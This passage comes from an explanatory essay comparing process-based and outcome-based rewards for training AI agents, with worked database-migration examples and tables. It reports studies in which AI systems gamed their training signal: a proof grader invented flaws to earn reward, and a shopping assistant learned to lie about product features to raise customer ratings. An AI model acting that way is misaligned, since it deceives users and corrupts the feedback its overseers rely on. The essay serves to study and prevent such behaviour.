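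However, if the recorded agent tested its backup in 1% of the runs that reached step 4 and the new one always does, *C* is at least 100. If the old agent never tested it, the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also compares having only the total reward with having the true reward of each step. In the database move, every step's true reward is 0 until the end, so revealing those rewards would add no information. An expert's opinion of the backup might add a lot, but the theorem doesn't cover that kind of feedback.

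Jia and colleagues also proved that advantages make good step rewards, while *Q*-values may not. The sum of an old policy's advantages, averaged over a new policy's runs, equals the new policy's average return minus the old one's. The old policy's return is fixed, so maximising this sum maximises the new policy's return. *Q*-values lack this property because adding them up counts the same expected future reward again at every step.

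DeepSeek later returned to grading the reasoning, because a correct answer can come from flawed logic and many proofs have no numerical answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader to score whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, which avoids dividing them into steps. At first, training rewarded the grader only for its own result, a score that matched an expert's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws.

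Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws existed. With its help, the average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second grader made that measurement. The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of its self-assessment.

A model that wrote a worthless proof and correctly explained why it was worthless could earn a reward of 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect earned 0. Human experts checked the finished model's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and judged that it had solved five of the six problems.

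### Feedback after simulated consequences

People who rate an AI's advice have to guess how it will turn out, and the AI can influence their guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. Customers wanted a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which products had it. In training, a larger language model played the customer. When this model rated the assistant right after the conversation, the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings rose, but customers benefited less.

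Under RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the simulated customer gives a rating only after making a decision and learning whether the product meets the requirement. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants.

| | Rated immediately in training | Rated after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
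| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The actual benefit was −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid. People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings would not have shown the difference.

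A rating that changes after the customer sees the result does not necessarily show outcome bias. The customer did not know whether the television had 8K resolution, and the result showed that the assistant had misled her. Luck played little part, since the television either had the feature or didn't. But if an assistant honestly recommended a reliable television and the simulation showed it breaking in the first month, a low rating would penalize good advice. A trainer could reduce that noise by showing the customer several simulated results.

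Farquhar and colleagues think feedback based on consequences is risky for future, more capable systems because agents may learn to manipulate the consequences, as in their loan experiment. But Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant can't distort their simulation if the simulator never sees the conversation. Hiding the conversation protects the forecast of what a product will do, but the customer's choice of product still depends on what the assistant said.

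### Holding people accountable for their process

Organisations also have to choose whether to hold staff accountable for their methods or their results, and experiments on people have given mixed results about which works better. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) had people make judgements from several cues. When the effects of the cues simply added up, people accountable for their method did better than people accountable for their accuracy. They had no such advantage in harder tasks where the cues interacted, perhaps because a method that is easy to explain is less useful in those tasks.

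Welton Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found the opposite over a longer period. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. The accuracy group forecast more accurately than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

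A forecasting tournament suits outcome grading well because forecasters answer many questions, learn the answers fairly soon and can't influence the events. Few managers or physicians get such frequent and clean feedback.

### Combining steps and results

Some schemes grade both the steps and the result, to try to get early information from the steps while keeping the agent directed at the goal. For example, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for programming tasks that adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning only if the final program is correct.

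Suppose a successful database move scores 1, and the grader adds 0.5 if the run also shows a habit it favours. If that habit is testing backups, always testing scores 0.84 × 1.5 = 1.26 on average and never testing scores 0.76. The gap is 0.50 instead of 0.08, so it shows up much sooner in training. But if the grader favours a harmful habit that lowers success from 80% to 60%, runs with the habit average 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90, against 0.80 without it, so training still reinforces the habit. Adding the bonus to failed runs too would be worse, since the average with the habit would rise to 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. Requiring success limits the damage from a biased grader, but it also denies credit to careful runs that fail by bad luck.

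Another option is to reward steps early in training and results at the end. Wang and colleagues trained an agent that assessed its own progress at every step, and they phased the step reward in and then out again. Their 4-billion-parameter model completed 96.9% of household chores, compared with 86.7% after GRPO. An agent that wrote the assessments and used them to choose its next action, but received no step reward, completed 91.4%, so about half of the gain came without the reward. In the web shop, success rose from 71.9% to 77.3% with the assessments alone and to 78.1% with the step reward added.

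The best mixture may also depend on the agent. In experiments described by Chen and colleagues, smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from a simpler scheme.

### Choosing by noise, foresight and repetition

Whether a grader should rely on steps or results depends on how noisy the results are, how well the grader can foresee consequences and how often the task repeats. In the database move, testing the backup raises the success rate by 8 points. With *n* runs of each kind, an estimate from results has a typical error of

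√((0.84 × 0.16 + 0.76 × 0.24) / *n*) = 0.56/√*n*.

A grader's forecast of the same gap has an error that doesn't depend on *n*.

| Typical error of the grader's forecast | Runs of each kind before results are as accurate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 790 |
| 5 points | about 130 |
| 10 points | about 32 |

A company that moves one database a week would need about five years of results to match the accuracy of a forecast with a typical error of 5 points, while a company that can run realistic simulations might need a day. When the results and the forecast are equally accurate, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to 3.5 points, if their errors are independent and the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low.

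The same reasoning suggests a different basis for each of these cases:

| Case | Noise in the result | Grader's foresight | Repetition | Better basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with a known answer | Low | Good for short solutions | Very frequent | Results, with a check of the reasoning if it matters |
| Unusual strategy in Go | Moderate | Poor | Very frequent | Results |
| One physician's decision to operate | High | Good if the odds are known | Once per patient | The decision |
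| Precaution against a rare disaster | Very high | Often good | Too rare to learn from | The steps |
| Database move in a realistic simulator | High | Good | Frequent | Both |
| Launch of a new kind of product | High | Poor | Once | Neither is reliable |

For the product launch, a grader can still ask the team to write down its reasons and estimated odds beforehand. That record won't show whether the launch was wise, but it will stop hindsight from changing people's memory of what the team knew.
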